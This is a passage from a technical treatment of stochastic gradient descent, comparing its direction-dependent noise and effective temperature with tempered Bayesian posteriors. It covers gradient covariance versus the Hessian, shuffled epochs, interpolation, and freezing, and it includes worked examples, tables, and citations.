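Take a unit eigenvector $v$ of the Hessian with curvature $h$, and let $c = v^{\top}Cv$ be the variance of single-example gradients along it. The stationary covariance of SGD near a quadratic minimum solves $H\Sigma + \Sigma H = \frac{\eta}{B}C$. Multiplying this equation by $v$ from both sides gives $2h\,v^{\top}\Sigma v = \frac{\eta}{B}c$, so the weights have variance $\frac{\eta c}{2Bh}$ along $v$. A tempered posterior with posterior temperature $T$ has variance $T/(nh)$ there. The two agree when

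$$T = \frac{n\eta c}{2B},$$

which is the isotropic formula with $c$ in place of $\sigma^2$. (In this section $T$ means the posterior temperature unless the text calls it a loss temperature.)

Setting $C = H$, as for a correct model at its optimum, gives $c = h$ and the equal spread $\Sigma = \frac{\eta}{2B}I$ found earlier. The corresponding temperature is

$$T(h) = \frac{n\eta h}{2B},$$

which falls to zero with the curvature. In the running example:

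| Curvature $h$ | Steps to relax, about $1/(\eta h)$ | Standard deviation under SGD | Standard deviation under the posterior | $T(h)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.020 | 0.0045 | 19.5 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 0.020 | 0.045 | 0.195 |
| 0.0001 | 100,000 | 0.020 | 0.45 | 0.00195 |

The run is hotter than the Bayesian posterior in directions with curvature above 0.051 and colder in all the others.

An average temperature hides the differences between directions. At small learning rates the mean training loss exceeds its minimum by $\frac{\eta}{4B}\mathrm{tr}(C)$, whatever the shape of $C$, so a temperature computed from the excess loss is the average of $T$ over all directions. Suppose a network has a million parameters, with curvature 1 in 100 directions and 0.0001 in the rest, and the variance of the gradient noise in each direction is proportional to the curvature. Then no direction is at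 the average temperature. The 100 steep directions are about five thousand times hotter than the average, and the other 999,900 are at about half of it.

### Long times and small curvatures

The table gives stationary values, and flat directions may not reach them before the run ends. Start many runs exactly at the minimum and let $t = \eta k$ be the elapsed time after $k$ steps. With $C = H$, the variance in a direction of curvature $h$ grows as

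$$\frac{\eta}{2B}\left(1 - e^{-2ht}\right).$$

This approaches $\eta/(2B)$ as $t$ goes to infinity with $h$ fixed and positive, but it approaches zero as $h$ goes to zero with $t$ fixed. The limits do not commute, so the variance in a nearly flat direction is meaningful only for a given run length. After 100 epochs of the running example, a direction of curvature 0.0001 has reached 54% of its stationary variance, and one of curvature $10^{-6}$ has reached 0.8%.

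Before a direction has relaxed, its variance is about $\eta h t/B$, which gives an inferred temperature of $n\eta h^2t/B$. This temperature is proportional to the square of the curvature, so flat directions look even colder in a short run than in a long one. SGD with $C = H$ has hardly any noise in nearly flat directions, and none where the curvature is exactly zero. Langevin noise has the same strength in every direction, so as the curvature goes to zero at a fixed time, the variance approaches $2t$ times the loss temperature instead of zero.

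### Does the gradient covariance equal the Hessian?

The usual argument for $C = H$ compares both matrices with the Fisher matrix. The Hessian equals the Fisher matrix at the true parameters and, according to *The Anisotropic Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2018), approximately equals it nearby. Close to a minimum, the mean gradient is small, so $C$ is roughly the mean outer product of single-example gradients. If the labels look like samples from the model's own predictions, this mean outer product is also the Fisher matrix.

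Xie, Sato and Sugiyama (2020), in *A Diffusion Theory for Deep Learning Dynamics*, tested the result on a three-layer fully connected network trained on MNIST. They wrote both matrices in the Hessian's eigenbasis and plotted the entries of one against the other, for Hessian entries between $10^{-4}$ and 0.5. The correlation reached 0.999. On the Avila dataset, they found $C \approx 1.004\,H$. Kühn and Rosenow (2023), in *Correlated Noise in Epoch-Based Stochastic Gradient Descent*, review several similar comparisons by other groups, including one that found a close match in a convolutional network and one that found a reasonably good match in a transformer.

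A correlation of 0.999 is weaker evidence than it sounds, because large entries dominate it and it would be just as high if $C$ were a tenth of $H$. The plotted range also leaves out curvatures below $10^{-4}$, where most directions in a large network may lie. The Avila result does determine the constant of proportionality, but only for one network on one small problem.

Thomas, Pedregosa and colleagues (2019) show in *On the interplay between noise and curvature* that the constant can be wrong. Their simplest counterexample is estimating the mean of some data by least squares. The Hessian and the Fisher matrix are both the identity, but $C$ is the covariance of the data, which can be any covariance matrix, and more data does not bring it closer to the identity. They also bound the distance between the matrices by the $\chi^2$ divergence between the data distribution and the model. This bound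 is of little use for a network with low average loss, because a single example to which the model gives a very small probability can make the divergence huge.

For least-squares regression with label noise of variance $s$, the gradient covariance $C$ equals $sH$, where $H$ is the Hessian. The noise then has the same shape as the Hessian, but every temperature in the table must be multiplied by $s$. Deep networks may be somewhat similar, since Thomas and colleagues found the two matrices "remarkably aligned, albeit with different scales" in networks trained on standard datasets. The factor can also be very small. Schmid and Murray point out that with noiseless targets the gradient covariance vanishes at an interpolating minimum, so they compute it directly in their experiments instead of substituting the Hessian.

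Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026) argue in *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature* that the shape is often wrong as well. Each training image has one fixed label, so the model matches the training distribution only if it gives each image's label a probability of 1, which a softmax classifier can do only with infinitely large weights. They also argue from units that doubling the loss function doubles $H$ but quadruples $C$, so any constant of proportionality between them must scale with the loss.

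Their alternative starts from the Hessians $h_p$ of single examples. They pair examples of the same class whose activations in a given layer are similar, and work out which small change of the layer's weights would have the same effect as swapping one example for the other. The difference between the two gradients is then roughly the single-example Hessian times this weight change. This leads to

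$$C \propto \mathbb{E}_p\big[h_p^2\big], \qquad\text{whereas}\qquad H = \mathbb{E}_p\big[h_p\big].$$

Suppose first that each $h_p$ has a single nonzero eigenvalue, of the same size for every example. Squaring $h_p$ then only multiplies it by that eigenvalue, and $C$ is proportional to $H$. If instead all examples had the same Hessian, $C$ would be proportional to $H^2$. Real layers fall between these extremes. Within single fully connected layers, Zhang and colleagues fit the diagonal entries with a power law,

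$$C_{ii} \propto H_{ii}^{\gamma}, \qquad 1 \le \gamma \le 2,$$

and find $\gamma$ close to 1 for squared error and above 1 for cross-entropy. They trace the difference to the examples with the largest curvature, which under cross-entropy also tend to line up with the steepest directions of the overall loss. Under squared error, the size and the alignment are effectively independent.

If the same power law holds along Hessian eigenvectors, then $T$ is proportional to $h^{\gamma}$. A hundredfold drop in curvature then lowers the temperature by a factor of 100 at $\gamma = 1$, 1,000 at $\gamma = 1.5$ and 10,000 at $\gamma = 2$. So the temperature still varies between directions when $C = H$ fails, and with cross-entropy, the loss that most classifiers use, it varies more than it would if $C = H$ held.

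### Measuring the weights instead of the gradients

A more direct test is to continue training a trained network and measure the variance of its weights in each direction. Under a Gibbs distribution of the loss, this variance would be proportional to $1/h$, while under SGD with $C \propto H$ it would not depend on $h$.

Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2021), in *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD*, resumed training of a ResNet-18 image classifier on ImageNet and projected its path onto the steepest and thirtieth-steepest Hessian eigenvectors. The curvatures differed by a factor of about 6, so a Gibbs distribution would be about 2.4 times wider in the flatter direction. The path was about equally wide in both. This supports $C \propto H$, but only among the 30 steepest of the network's millions of directions.

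Feng and Tu (2020), in *How neural networks find generalizable solutions*, looked at flatter directions and found something stranger. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 50 units on MNIST, followed the 2,500 weights between the hidden layers for 10 epochs late in training, and split the motion into principal components. These are perpendicular directions in order of variance. The first component was a steady drift. Of the remaining variance, over 90% lay in the next few dozen components. For each component they measured the flatness $F_i$, the width of the region in which the loss stays below $e$ times its minimum, and found

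$$\text{variance} \propto F_i^{-4}.$$

Near the minimum, curvature is proportional to $1/F_i^2$, so the variance grew roughly as the square of the curvature. Under a Gibbs distribution, the variance would have been proportional to $F_i^2$. Feng and Tu attribute the observed inverse relation between variance and flatness to an effective temperature that is higher where the loss is steeper. Their model of random minibatch losses predicts an exponent of about 2 instead of 4. *Stochastic Gradient Descent and Anomaly of Variance-flatness Relation in Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) calls the result counter-intuitive, and *Weight fluctuations in (deep) linear neural networks* (2023) looks for a first-principles derivation in networks without nonlinearities.

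The sign of the relation is easier to believe than the exponent. Feng and Tu note that relaxation is slow when the loss is small, and over a window much shorter than the relaxation time, the variance follows the strength of the noise. With $C \propto H^{\gamma}$, that alone would give an exponent between 1 and 2 in the curvature. Kühn and Rosenow show that the principal component analysis also distorts the result, because the trajectory is short compared with the number of weights. Even a random walk with no preferred direction has a few dominant principal components, since the components follow the directions that particular walk happened to take.

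### Sampling without replacement

Kühn and Rosenow attribute the low variance in flat directions to the way nearly every practical training run draws its minibatches. The data is shuffled once per epoch, and each example is then used exactly once. This barely changes the noise of a single minibatch, but it has a much larger effect on how the noise is correlated between minibatches. If the weights hardly move during an epoch, the minibatch gradients average to the full gradient, so the noise terms of that epoch add up to zero. Noise in one direction therefore makes noise in the opposite direction slightly more likely for the rest of the epoch.

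With $M = n/B$ minibatches per epoch and fixed weights, the covariance between the noise at one step and at a step $j$ later is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\xi_k, \xi_{k+j}) = -\,\frac{M-j}{M(M-1)}\,\mathrm{Cov}(\xi_k,\xi_k), \qquad 1 \le j \le M.$$

Each correlation is at most about $1/M$, but there are many of them. A steep direction forgets each kick within a few steps and does not notice. A flat direction adds up the kicks of the whole epoch, and they cancel. In such a direction the noise carries the weight away from its starting point and back again within each epoch. After a fraction $s$ of the epoch, the variance of this excursion is $s(1-s)$ times $M\eta^2$ times the noise variance of one minibatch gradient. The average of $s(1-s)$ is $1/6$, so with $C = H$ and no momentum the variance is

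$$\frac{M\eta^2h}{6B}$$

instead of $\eta/(2B)$. The two expressions are equal at a curvature of $3/(\eta M)$, where the relaxation time is a third of an epoch. With momentum $\mu$ the crossover moves to $3(1-\mu)/(\eta M)$. Above it, Kühn and Rosenow recover the ordinary result. Below it, the weight variance is proportional to the curvature and the temperature to its square.

The crossover in the running example is at a curvature of 0.077. The temperature stays at 19.5 in the direction of curvature 1, but falls from 0.195 to 0.025 at curvature 0.01 and from 0.00195 to 0.0000025 at curvature 0.0001. Adding momentum of 0.9 would lower the crossover to 0.0077.

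Kühn and Rosenow tested this on LeNet, a small convolutional network with about 137,000 parameters, trained on CIFAR-10 with batches of 50 and momentum 0.9. After 100 epochs, the network classified the whole training set correctly. They then held the learning rate fixed for another 20 epochs, recorded all 20,000 steps, and projected them onto the 5,000 steepest Hessian eigenvectors. The correlations in the noise closely followed the formula. Above the crossover, the weight variance was roughly constant. Below it, the variance grew as the curvature to the power 1.08, compared with a predicted power of 1. The resulting loss fluctuations were 62% smaller than a constant variance would imply.

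There are two reasons for caution. First, the weights were still drifting, and Kühn and Rosenow subtracted a constant velocity before computing the variances. They warn that over longer windows the drift is less regular and the variance in flat directions could be higher. Second, the 20-epoch window is not much longer than the correlation time in those directions, about seven epochs, so the short window might have produced part of the effect. They argue against this, pointing out that the results changed considerably when they drew the examples differently.

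For directions that share eigenvectors with the noise, the possible scalings are:

| Case | Weight variance | Temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic noise (Gibbs distribution) | $h^{-1}$ | constant |
| $C \propto H$ | constant | $h$ |
| $C \propto H^{\gamma}$, Zhang and colleagues | $h^{\gamma-1}$ | $h^{\gamma}$ |
| $C \propto H$, shuffled epochs, below the crossover | $h$ | $h^2$ |
| Measurement by Feng and Tu | about $h^2$ | about $h^3$ |

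None of these groups found weights spreading further in flat directions, as they would at a single temperature. The results of Kunin and colleagues and of Kühn and Rosenow are consistent, with equal variance in the steepest directions and less in the flat ones. It seems safest to treat $T(h)$ as an upper estimate for flat directions in a run with shuffled epochs, at least when $C$ is no larger than $H$.

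Total variance is a poor test of whether SGD has one temperature or one per direction, because the predicted sum can be right even when the predictions for individual directions are wrong. Schmid and Murray predicted the summed variance of all the weights in a small classifier of two MNIST digits to within 10% at low and intermediate noise. This is good evidence that their equation for the covariance works over the 200 steps they followed, starting partway through training. At higher noise, the prediction failed as the distribution of losses across runs became heavy-tailed.

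### Probability currents and the modified loss

So far each direction has behaved like a separate system with its own temperature. This description holds only if the noise in different directions is uncorrelated.

With a constant covariance $C$, the spreading flow of probability is $-\frac{\eta}{2B}C\nabla p$. If $C = H$ near a quadratic minimum at the origin, it still cancels the downhill flow everywhere, but for a different density:

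$$p(\theta) \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{B}{\eta}\,\|\theta\|^2\right).$$

This is a Gibbs distribution for a function that rises equally in all directions, whatever the shape of the actual loss. Kunin and colleagues call such a function the modified loss. Anisotropic noise therefore changes the stationary distribution but does not always produce currents.

Currents appear when the noise in a steep direction is correlated with the noise in a flat one. Suppose the steep and flat curvatures are 1 and 0.01, and a kick typically pushes both coordinates up or both down. Fifty steps after an upward kick in the running example, the steep coordinate has lost over 99% of its displacement and the flat one only 5%. The weights move out along a diagonal, return quickly along the steep axis, and then slowly along the flat one. A downward kick produces the same path turned by 180 degrees, so the weights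 rotate in the same direction. These rotations add up to a steady circulation of probability, even though the density does not change.

For constant noise and a quadratic loss, the calculation is short. Let $C_{ij}$ be the entries of $C$ in the basis of Hessian eigenvectors. The stationary covariance is $\Sigma_{ij} = \frac{\eta}{B}\,C_{ij}/(h_i + h_j)$, and the net flow is $-A\,\Sigma^{-1}\theta\,p$ with

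$$A_{ij} = \frac{\eta}{2B}\,C_{ij}\,\frac{h_i - h_j}{h_i + h_j}.$$

This matrix is antisymmetric, so it describes a rotation. It vanishes if $C$ and $H$ share their eigenvectors, or if all the curvatures are equal. Zhang and colleagues measured the off-diagonal entries for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. In the 100 steepest directions, the average absolute correlation between the noise along two eigenvectors was 0.066, compared with about 0.2 after a random rotation of $C$. The currents in such a network are probably weak in most pairs of directions, but they are not zero.

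Chaudhari and Soatto proposed in 2018 that a modified loss and probability currents govern the late phase of SGD but, according to Kunin and colleagues, gave no explicit expressions for either. Kunin and colleagues derive both for linear regression with momentum, tracking both the position and velocity of the weights. In their model the currents run between position and velocity, as in a swinging pendulum, and the ResNet-18 path did show noisy rotations of this kind. These rotations are consistent with a Gibbs distribution, since a pendulum in a warm gas also swings and its positions still follow one. The evidence against a Gibbs distribution is the equal spread in directions of unequal curvature. Kunin and colleagues also doubt Chaudhari and Soatto's suggestion that SGD settles into closed cycles, because oscillations at many unrelated frequencies will rarely return to the same point.

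### Effects on the choice between solutions

Within one quadratic minimum, unequal temperatures change only the shape of a Gaussian. Over longer distances they also change which solutions SGD prefers. Yang, Tang and Tu (2022), in *Stochastic gradient descent introduces an effective landscape-dependent regularization favoring flat solutions*, show this in a model with two parameters,

$$L(x, y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lambda(x)\,y^2 .$$

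Every point with $y = 0$ is a minimum, and $\lambda(x)$ is the curvature across the valley at position $x$, not a learning coefficient. Let the noise across the valley be $\kappa$ times as strong as the noise along it. After averaging over $y$, the probability of being at $x$ is proportional to $\lambda(x)^{-\kappa/2}$. If the noise is isotropic ($\kappa = 1$), a position with half the curvature is 1.4 times as likely. If $\kappa = 10$, it is 32 times as likely. A Bayesian who observed this stronger preference and assumed isotropic noise would conclude that the posterior strongly favours flat solutions, when most of the preference comes from the noise.

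In a second version of the model, Yang and colleagues create the noise by shifting the whole loss function at random for each minibatch, which makes $C$ proportional to $H^2$. The two matrices share eigenvectors at every point, but they change from point to point, which is enough to produce currents. Yang and colleagues solved numerically for the stationary state and found probability circulating around the final solution. At high noise, the circulation helped hold the system at flat solutions that were not minima of the original loss.

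Xie and colleagues reach a related conclusion about separate minima. Langevin dynamics escapes over a barrier of height $\Delta L$ after a time that grows as $e^{\Delta L/T}$, with $T$ the loss temperature. For SGD with $C = H$, the loss temperature along the escape direction is $\eta h/(2B)$, which depends on the minimum it is leaving. Their formula for the escape time contains the factor

$$\exp\!\left[\frac{2B\,\Delta L}{\eta}\left(\frac{s}{h_a} + \frac{1-s}{|h_b|}\right)\right],$$

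where $h_a$ and $h_b$ are the curvatures in that direction at the minimum and at the top of the barrier, and $s$ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the path. Take a barrier of 0.004 in the running example. If both curvatures have size 1, the exponent is about 10 and the factor about 28,000. If both have size 0.5, the exponent doubles and the factor is nearly 800 million. In simulations on a standard test function, the measured escape times followed the predicted dependence on curvature, batch size and learning rate with correlations above 0.99. The formula relies on $C \approx H$ all the way from the minimum to the barrier, which is a good deal to ask of a real network. If it holds even roughly, SGD favours flat minima exponentially more strongly than Langevin dynamics does, and no single value of $\beta$ reproduces the time it spends in each.

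## Checking the remaining training loss: interpolation against irreducible loss

Every temperature computed so far contains the gradient covariance $C$ as a factor. If the single-example gradients all shrink to zero, so do $C$ and the temperature, whatever the learning rate and batch size. Whether this happens depends mostly on how much training loss remains at the end of the run.

### Why zero loss means zero noise

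Some losses, such as squared error and cross-entropy, can't be negative. At an interpolating minimum $\theta^*$ of such a loss, every training example has zero loss, so each $\ell_i$ is at its lowest possible value. A differentiable function has zero gradient at its lowest point, so $\nabla\ell_i(\theta^*) = 0$ for every $i$. $C$ is computed from the differences between these gradients and their mean, which are all zero, so $C(\theta^*) = 0$.

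Ziyin, Liu and colleagues (2021) give this short proof in *Strength of Minibatch Noise in SGD*. It rules out $C \approx H$ at an interpolating minimum unless the Hessian is zero too. Every minibatch gradient is exactly zero at an interpolating minimum, so a run that arrives there stays. At an ordinary minimum, the single-example gradients cancel only on average, so minibatches still move the parameters randomly.

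Linear regression shows how the noise behaves on the way. Let the labels be a linear function of Gaussian inputs plus label noise of variance $s$, and let the data be unlimited. The lemma that Ziyin and colleagues derive then amounts to

$$C(\theta) = 2L(\theta)\,H + \nabla L\,\nabla L^{\top},$$

and Wu, Wang and Su (2022), in *The alignment property of SGD noise*, prove the same formula for linear networks without label noise. The first term is proportional to the loss and dominates near a minimum, where the mean gradient is small. At the best parameters the loss is $s/2$, which gives back $C = sH$. For small learning rates and reasonably large batches, the parameters then have covariance

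$$\Sigma \approx \frac{\eta s}{2B}\,I .$$

Without label noise, $\Sigma = 0$.

The exact result includes a feedback loop that the approximation omits. Noise pushes the parameters away from the minimum, which raises the loss, which raises the noise. At small learning rates, this multiplies $\Sigma$ by about $1/(1 - \eta\,\mathrm{tr}(H)/(2B))$. In the running example, $\Sigma$ increases by 4% if the curvatures sum to $\mathrm{tr}(H) = 100$, and the variance becomes infinite when the sum reaches about 2,560.

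A large enough model can fit random labels, so their presence does not guarantee that any of this noise survives. Ziyin and colleagues also analyze regression with $n$ examples and $d$ parameters, both large. With more examples than parameters, the remaining noise is proportional to $s(1 - d/n)$, so half of it remains when the model has half as many parameters as examples. With fewer examples than parameters, the model fits the label noise exactly and no noise remains. In their simulation with 1,000 parameters, the fluctuations were absent below 1,000 examples and grew gradually above it. The training loss is therefore the one that matters here, since a high test loss does not guarantee that the run has a temperature.

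### One parameter, worked in full

The case of a single parameter $w$ can be solved completely. Let the input $x$ be Gaussian with mean zero and variance $h$, and the label pure noise $\epsilon$ of variance $s$, so that the best parameter is $w = 0$. (Any other true value only shifts the origin.) The loss on one example is $\frac{1}{2}(wx - \epsilon)^2$, and its gradient is

$$wx^2 - x\epsilon .$$

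The mean gradient is $hw$, so $h$ is the curvature. A Gaussian has $\mathbb{E}[x^4] = 3h^2$, which makes the variance of $x^2$ equal to $2h^2$. The two parts of the gradient are uncorrelated, and their variances add up to

$$C(w) = sh + 2h^2w^2 .$$

The first term is there at every $w$. The second comes from the misfit of the model and disappears at the minimum.

In one dimension the stationary state has no currents, so the downhill flow and the spreading flow must cancel at every point:

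$$-hw\,p - \frac{\eta}{2B}\,\frac{d}{dw}\big(C(w)\,p\big) = 0 .$$

Dividing by $Cp$ turns this into an equation for the logarithm of $Cp$,

$$\frac{d}{dw}\log(Cp) = -\frac{2B}{\eta}\,\frac{w}{s + 2hw^2},$$

whose solution is $Cp \propto (s + 2hw^2)^{-B/(2\eta h)}$. Dividing by $C$ once more gives the density

$$p(w) \propto \big(s + 2hw^2\big)^{-1 - B/(2\eta h)} .$$

When $w^2$ is well below $s/(2h)$, the label noise dominates and the density is close to a Gaussian with variance $\eta s/(2B)$, as in the general result above. Raising $s$ widens this region. Far outside it, the density falls off as the power law $|w|^{-2-B/(\eta h)}$ instead of exponentially in $w^2$.

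These tails usually don't matter. With $h = 1$ and the settings of the running example, the crossover lies about 36 standard deviations from the minimum, and the density beyond it falls as $|w|^{-1282}$, so no run would show the difference. The tails matter when $\eta h$ is close to $B$. With a batch size of 1 and $\eta h = 0.5$, the density falls only as $|w|^{-4}$, and large excursions are common. The exact power is uncertain at such settings because the differential equation approximates steps this large poorly. Ziyin and colleagues start from a continuous-time exponent whose leading term is twice as large, because their noise omits the $\nabla L\nabla L^{\top}$ term. They then correct the exponent for discrete steps and find good agreement with simulations.

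The temperature follows from the Gaussian part. With $h = 1$:

| Label noise $s$ | Standard deviation of $w$ | Posterior temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.020 | 19.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.0020 | 0.195 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00020 | 0.00195 |
| 0 | 0 | none |

The learning rate, batch size and nominal temperature are the same in every row. The last column is relative to the posterior for the loss that SGD minimizes, which assumes label noise of variance 1. A statistician who knew $s$ would use a narrower posterior, and relative to that one the temperature would be 19.5 for every positive $s$. It would still not be 19.5 in the last row, where $s = 0$.

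When $s = 0$, the formula gives $p \propto |w|^{-2-B/(\eta h)}$. The area under this curve near $w = 0$ is infinite for every learning rate and batch size, so no constant can turn it into a probability distribution. The discrete update shows what happens instead. Without label noise, one step of SGD is

$$w_{k+1} = \big(1 - \eta\,\overline{x^2}\big)\,w_k ,$$

where $\overline{x^2}$ is the average of $x^2$ over the minibatch. In the running example the factor is $0.9 \pm 0.0125$. The noise changes how fast $w$ shrinks but practically never pushes it outward, and after one epoch the distance to the minimum is about $10^{-18}$ of what it was.

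A little weight decay restores some gradient noise, because it pulls the parameters away from the interpolating solution and leaves some loss. With a true parameter of 1, curvature 1 and weight decay of $5\times10^{-4}$, the gradient variance at the new minimum is about $5\times10^{-7}$. This corresponds to a posterior temperature of $10^{-5}$, so in practice the parameters still barely fluctuate.

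### Does the noise follow the loss in real networks?

For a general model with squared error, Ziyin and colleagues derive

$$C(\theta) \approx 2L(\theta)\,H(\theta)$$

near a minimum with small loss. The temperature in a direction of curvature $h$ is then $n\eta L h/B$, or $39\,Lh$ in the running example. A remaining loss of 0.5 gives back the value of 19.5 at curvature 1, and a remaining loss of 0.001 gives 0.039.

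The derivation assumes that all training examples have nearly the same loss, which is hard to believe of a real dataset. Wu and colleagues checked and report that it never holds in practice. But they also show that a weaker condition is enough for much of the result, namely that the gradient of the network's output has a similar size on every example (measured with the Fisher matrix). To test the relation itself, they computed

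$$\frac{\mathrm{tr}(CF)}{2L\,\|F\|_F^2},$$

where $\|F\|_F$ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries. The ratio is 1 if $C = 2LF$. It stayed well above zero throughout training in linear networks, random-feature models, fully connected networks and convolutional networks. For the convolutional network it fell only from about 1.05 to 1.0 as the number of parameters grew more than a hundredfold. Steep directions dominate both traces, so the measurement says little about flat ones, but for steep directions the proportionality to the loss looks solid.

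Zero noise at a minimum does not mean that SGD can stay near it. The noise grows with distance, and if it grows fast enough, a small displacement gets larger instead of smaller. Wu and colleagues prove that SGD can remain stable around an interpolating minimum only if

$$\|H\|_F \le \frac{1}{\eta}\sqrt{\frac{B}{\mu_0}},$$

where $\mu_0$ is a lower bound on an alignment ratio like the one above. From sharper minima it escapes exponentially fast. With $\mu_0 = 1$ the limit in the running example is 113. A minimum with 128 directions of curvature 10 sits right at this limit, although each direction on its own is comfortably below the stability threshold of 20.

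Ziyin and colleagues remark that a model at a global minimum has zero probability of escaping. This is true exactly at the minimum, but it doesn't apply to a run that is only close to an unstable one. Near an interpolating minimum, SGD either converges to it or moves away, rather than settling into fluctuations of a fixed size as it would at a constant nonzero effective temperature.

### Invariant distributions when noise scales with loss

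Wojtowytsch (2021), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Noise of Machine Learning Type Part II*, studies what replaces the Gibbs distribution in many dimensions. His "machine learning type" noise has a covariance bounded by a multiple of the loss, so it vanishes wherever the loss is zero, and it also has low rank. To get explicit answers he drops the low rank and lets the noise be isotropic, with a strength exactly proportional to the loss. In the notation of Langevin dynamics, this is

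$$d\theta = -\nabla L\,dt + \sqrt{2\tau L(\theta)}\;dW .$$

The constant temperature $T$ has become $\tau L(\theta)$, where $\tau$ sets the amount of noise per unit of loss. The two flows still cancel, now for the density

$$p(\theta) \propto L(\theta)^{-1-1/\tau} .$$

What this means depends on whether the loss reaches zero. Suppose first that it has a positive minimum $L_{\min}$. Close to that minimum, $\log L$ is approximately $\log L_{\min} + (L - L_{\min})/L_{\min}$, so for small $\tau$ the density is roughly

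$$p(\theta) \propto e^{-L/(\tau L_{\min})} .$$

This is a Gibbs distribution whose loss temperature, $\tau L_{\min}$, is proportional to the irreducible loss. The approximation holds only if the excess loss, about $d\tau L_{\min}/2$ for $d$ parameters, stays well below $L_{\min}$, so $\tau$ must be much smaller than $2/d$. Wojtowytsch proves that, for a loss that grows quadratically and stays above zero, the distribution of the parameters approaches this density exponentially fast under nearly the same condition, $\tau < 2/(d-2)$.

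Now suppose that the loss reaches zero on a whole surface of solutions, as it typically does when a model has more parameters than examples. Let $k$ be the number of directions perpendicular to the surface. At a small distance $r$ from it, the loss is proportional to $r^2$ and the available volume to $r^{k-1}$, so the total probability near the surface is finite only if

$$k > 2 + \frac{2}{\tau} .$$

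With weaker noise than this, every invariant distribution lies entirely on the surface, where the parameters don't move. The condition depends on $k$ because noise keeps the parameters off the surface more easily when there are more perpendicular directions. If the curvature is 1 in every perpendicular direction, regression noise in the running example corresponds to $\tau = \eta h/B = 0.00078$, and the threshold is $k \approx 2{,}560$. The variance in the regression formula also becomes infinite at this threshold.

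The noise must be above the threshold but weak enough that the parameters do not escape to infinity. Both conditions can hold only if the loss grows faster than quadratically at large distances. If the loss is purely quadratic, no noise level satisfies both, so the parameters either collapse or escape to infinity.

Assigning temperature zero to a collapsed run is misleading when there are many solutions. As a Gibbs distribution cools towards zero, it approaches definite weights on the solution surface, proportional to one over the square root of the product of the perpendicular curvatures. A collapsed run has no such weights. Wojtowytsch expects its endpoint to depend on where it started, because the noise vanishes before the parameters can explore the surface. Just above the threshold, the starting point should not matter, but the preference among solutions still differs from the Gibbs one.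 With two perpendicular directions, lowering one curvature from 1 to 0.01 makes a solution 10 times as likely in the cold Gibbs limit and 3.8 times as likely under Wojtowytsch's formula.

The isotropic model has limits. Two networks can have the same loss even though one is slightly wrong on every example and the other is badly wrong on a few, and there's no reason to expect the same gradient noise from both.

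### Freezing before the end of training

If the noise fades during training, there should be a moment after which a run can no longer change basins. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, looked for this moment in a multilayer network trained on MNIST. They saved checkpoints along an SGD run and continued each one with full-batch gradient descent, which has no noise and descends within the basin where it starts. To judge whether two endpoints shared a basin, they compared which test images the networks misclassified. Comparing weights could mislead, because networks with very different weights can compute the same function.

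Continuations from early checkpoints reached different endpoints, and those from later checkpoints reached endpoints with lower test loss, in flatter valleys. Continuations started after a certain time all reached similar endpoints. Yang and colleagues call this the freezing time and find that, under most settings, it comes by the time the network classifies the whole training set correctly. So the network has typically settled into a valley while some training loss remains.

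They repeated the experiment over a grid of learning rates from 0.002 to 0.1 and batch sizes from 10 to 500, with 20 runs from the same initialization at each setting. The freezing time, measured in units of $\eta$ times the number of steps, increased with $\eta/B$. Noisier runs also ended further apart and in flatter regions of the loss surface. The noise had only a small effect on test accuracy, as one would expect on a task this easy.

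A model with two valleys explains why the outcome differs from what a stationary distribution would predict. One valley is flatter than the other. As training proceeds, the barrier between them grows and both valleys become flatter, which weakens the noise because Yang and colleagues make it proportional to the Hessian. At any fixed stage of training, more noise weakens the preference for the flat valley. But more noise also delays freezing to a later stage, when that preference is stronger. The delay has the larger effect, so more noise makes training more likely to end in the flat valley. A researcher who counted the endpoints and inferred a temperature from a stationary formula would get the direction of the effect wrong.

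Their noise does not depend on the loss. With squared error, a factor proportional to the loss would presumably weaken the noise further and freeze the run earlier. Either way, how often runs end in each basin depends on conditions at the time of freezing, so a temperature measured from the last epochs cannot explain it.

### Cross-entropy on data that the network can separate

Cross-entropy loss has no interpolating minimum at any finite parameter values. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, training can usually keep reducing the loss indefinitely by making the network's outputs more extreme.

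With two classes, the margin $m$ of an example is the score of the correct class minus the score of the other. The loss is $\log(1 + e^{-m})$, which is close to $e^{-m}$ for large $m$, and its gradient is close to $-e^{-m}\,\nabla m$. The size of each gradient is therefore proportional to the loss of its example, which makes the covariance $C$ proportional to the square of the loss. Under squared error, $C$ was proportional to the loss, so the noise here vanishes faster relative to the loss.

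It vanishes more slowly in time. If a single weight controls the margin with $\nabla m = 1$, gradient descent gives $dm/dt = e^{-m}$, and hence

$$m \approx \log t, \qquad L \approx \frac{1}{t}, \qquad C \lesssim \frac{1}{t^2} .$$

After 100 epochs of the running example, $t$ is about 3,900. The loss is 0.00026, the gradient variance is at most about $7\times10^{-8}$, and the posterior temperature is at most about $10^{-6}$. All future noise can add at most $\eta/(Bt) \approx 2\times10^{-7}$ to the variance of the weight, which is a standard deviation of less than 0.0005. The weight keeps growing without limit, so the run has no stationary distribution, although a plot of its training loss would look flat.

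The margins still affect other measurements, such as test loss. In the MNIST experiment by Yang and colleagues, test loss rose late in training although test accuracy had levelled off, and they attribute the rise to increasingly extreme outputs. The tempered posterior can't be normalized here without a prior. Weight decay supplies one and gives SGD a finite minimum with positive loss, but the noise at that minimum may be tiny, as in the one-parameter example.

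The quadratic relation assumes that every example has a large margin. Earlier in training, a few misclassified examples can account for most of the loss. Each has a gradient of ordinary size, so $C$ is roughly proportional to their number, as is $L$. This may be why earlier experiments, which Ziyin and colleagues cite, found noise proportional to the loss for cross-entropy as well as squared error. Ambiguous or mislabelled images can keep a classifier in this state if it lacks the capacity to memorize them. An image classifier with 50,000 training examples and several million parameters usually has that capacity, so the 19.5 computed for the running example is best read as a value from before interpolation.

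### Language-model pretraining

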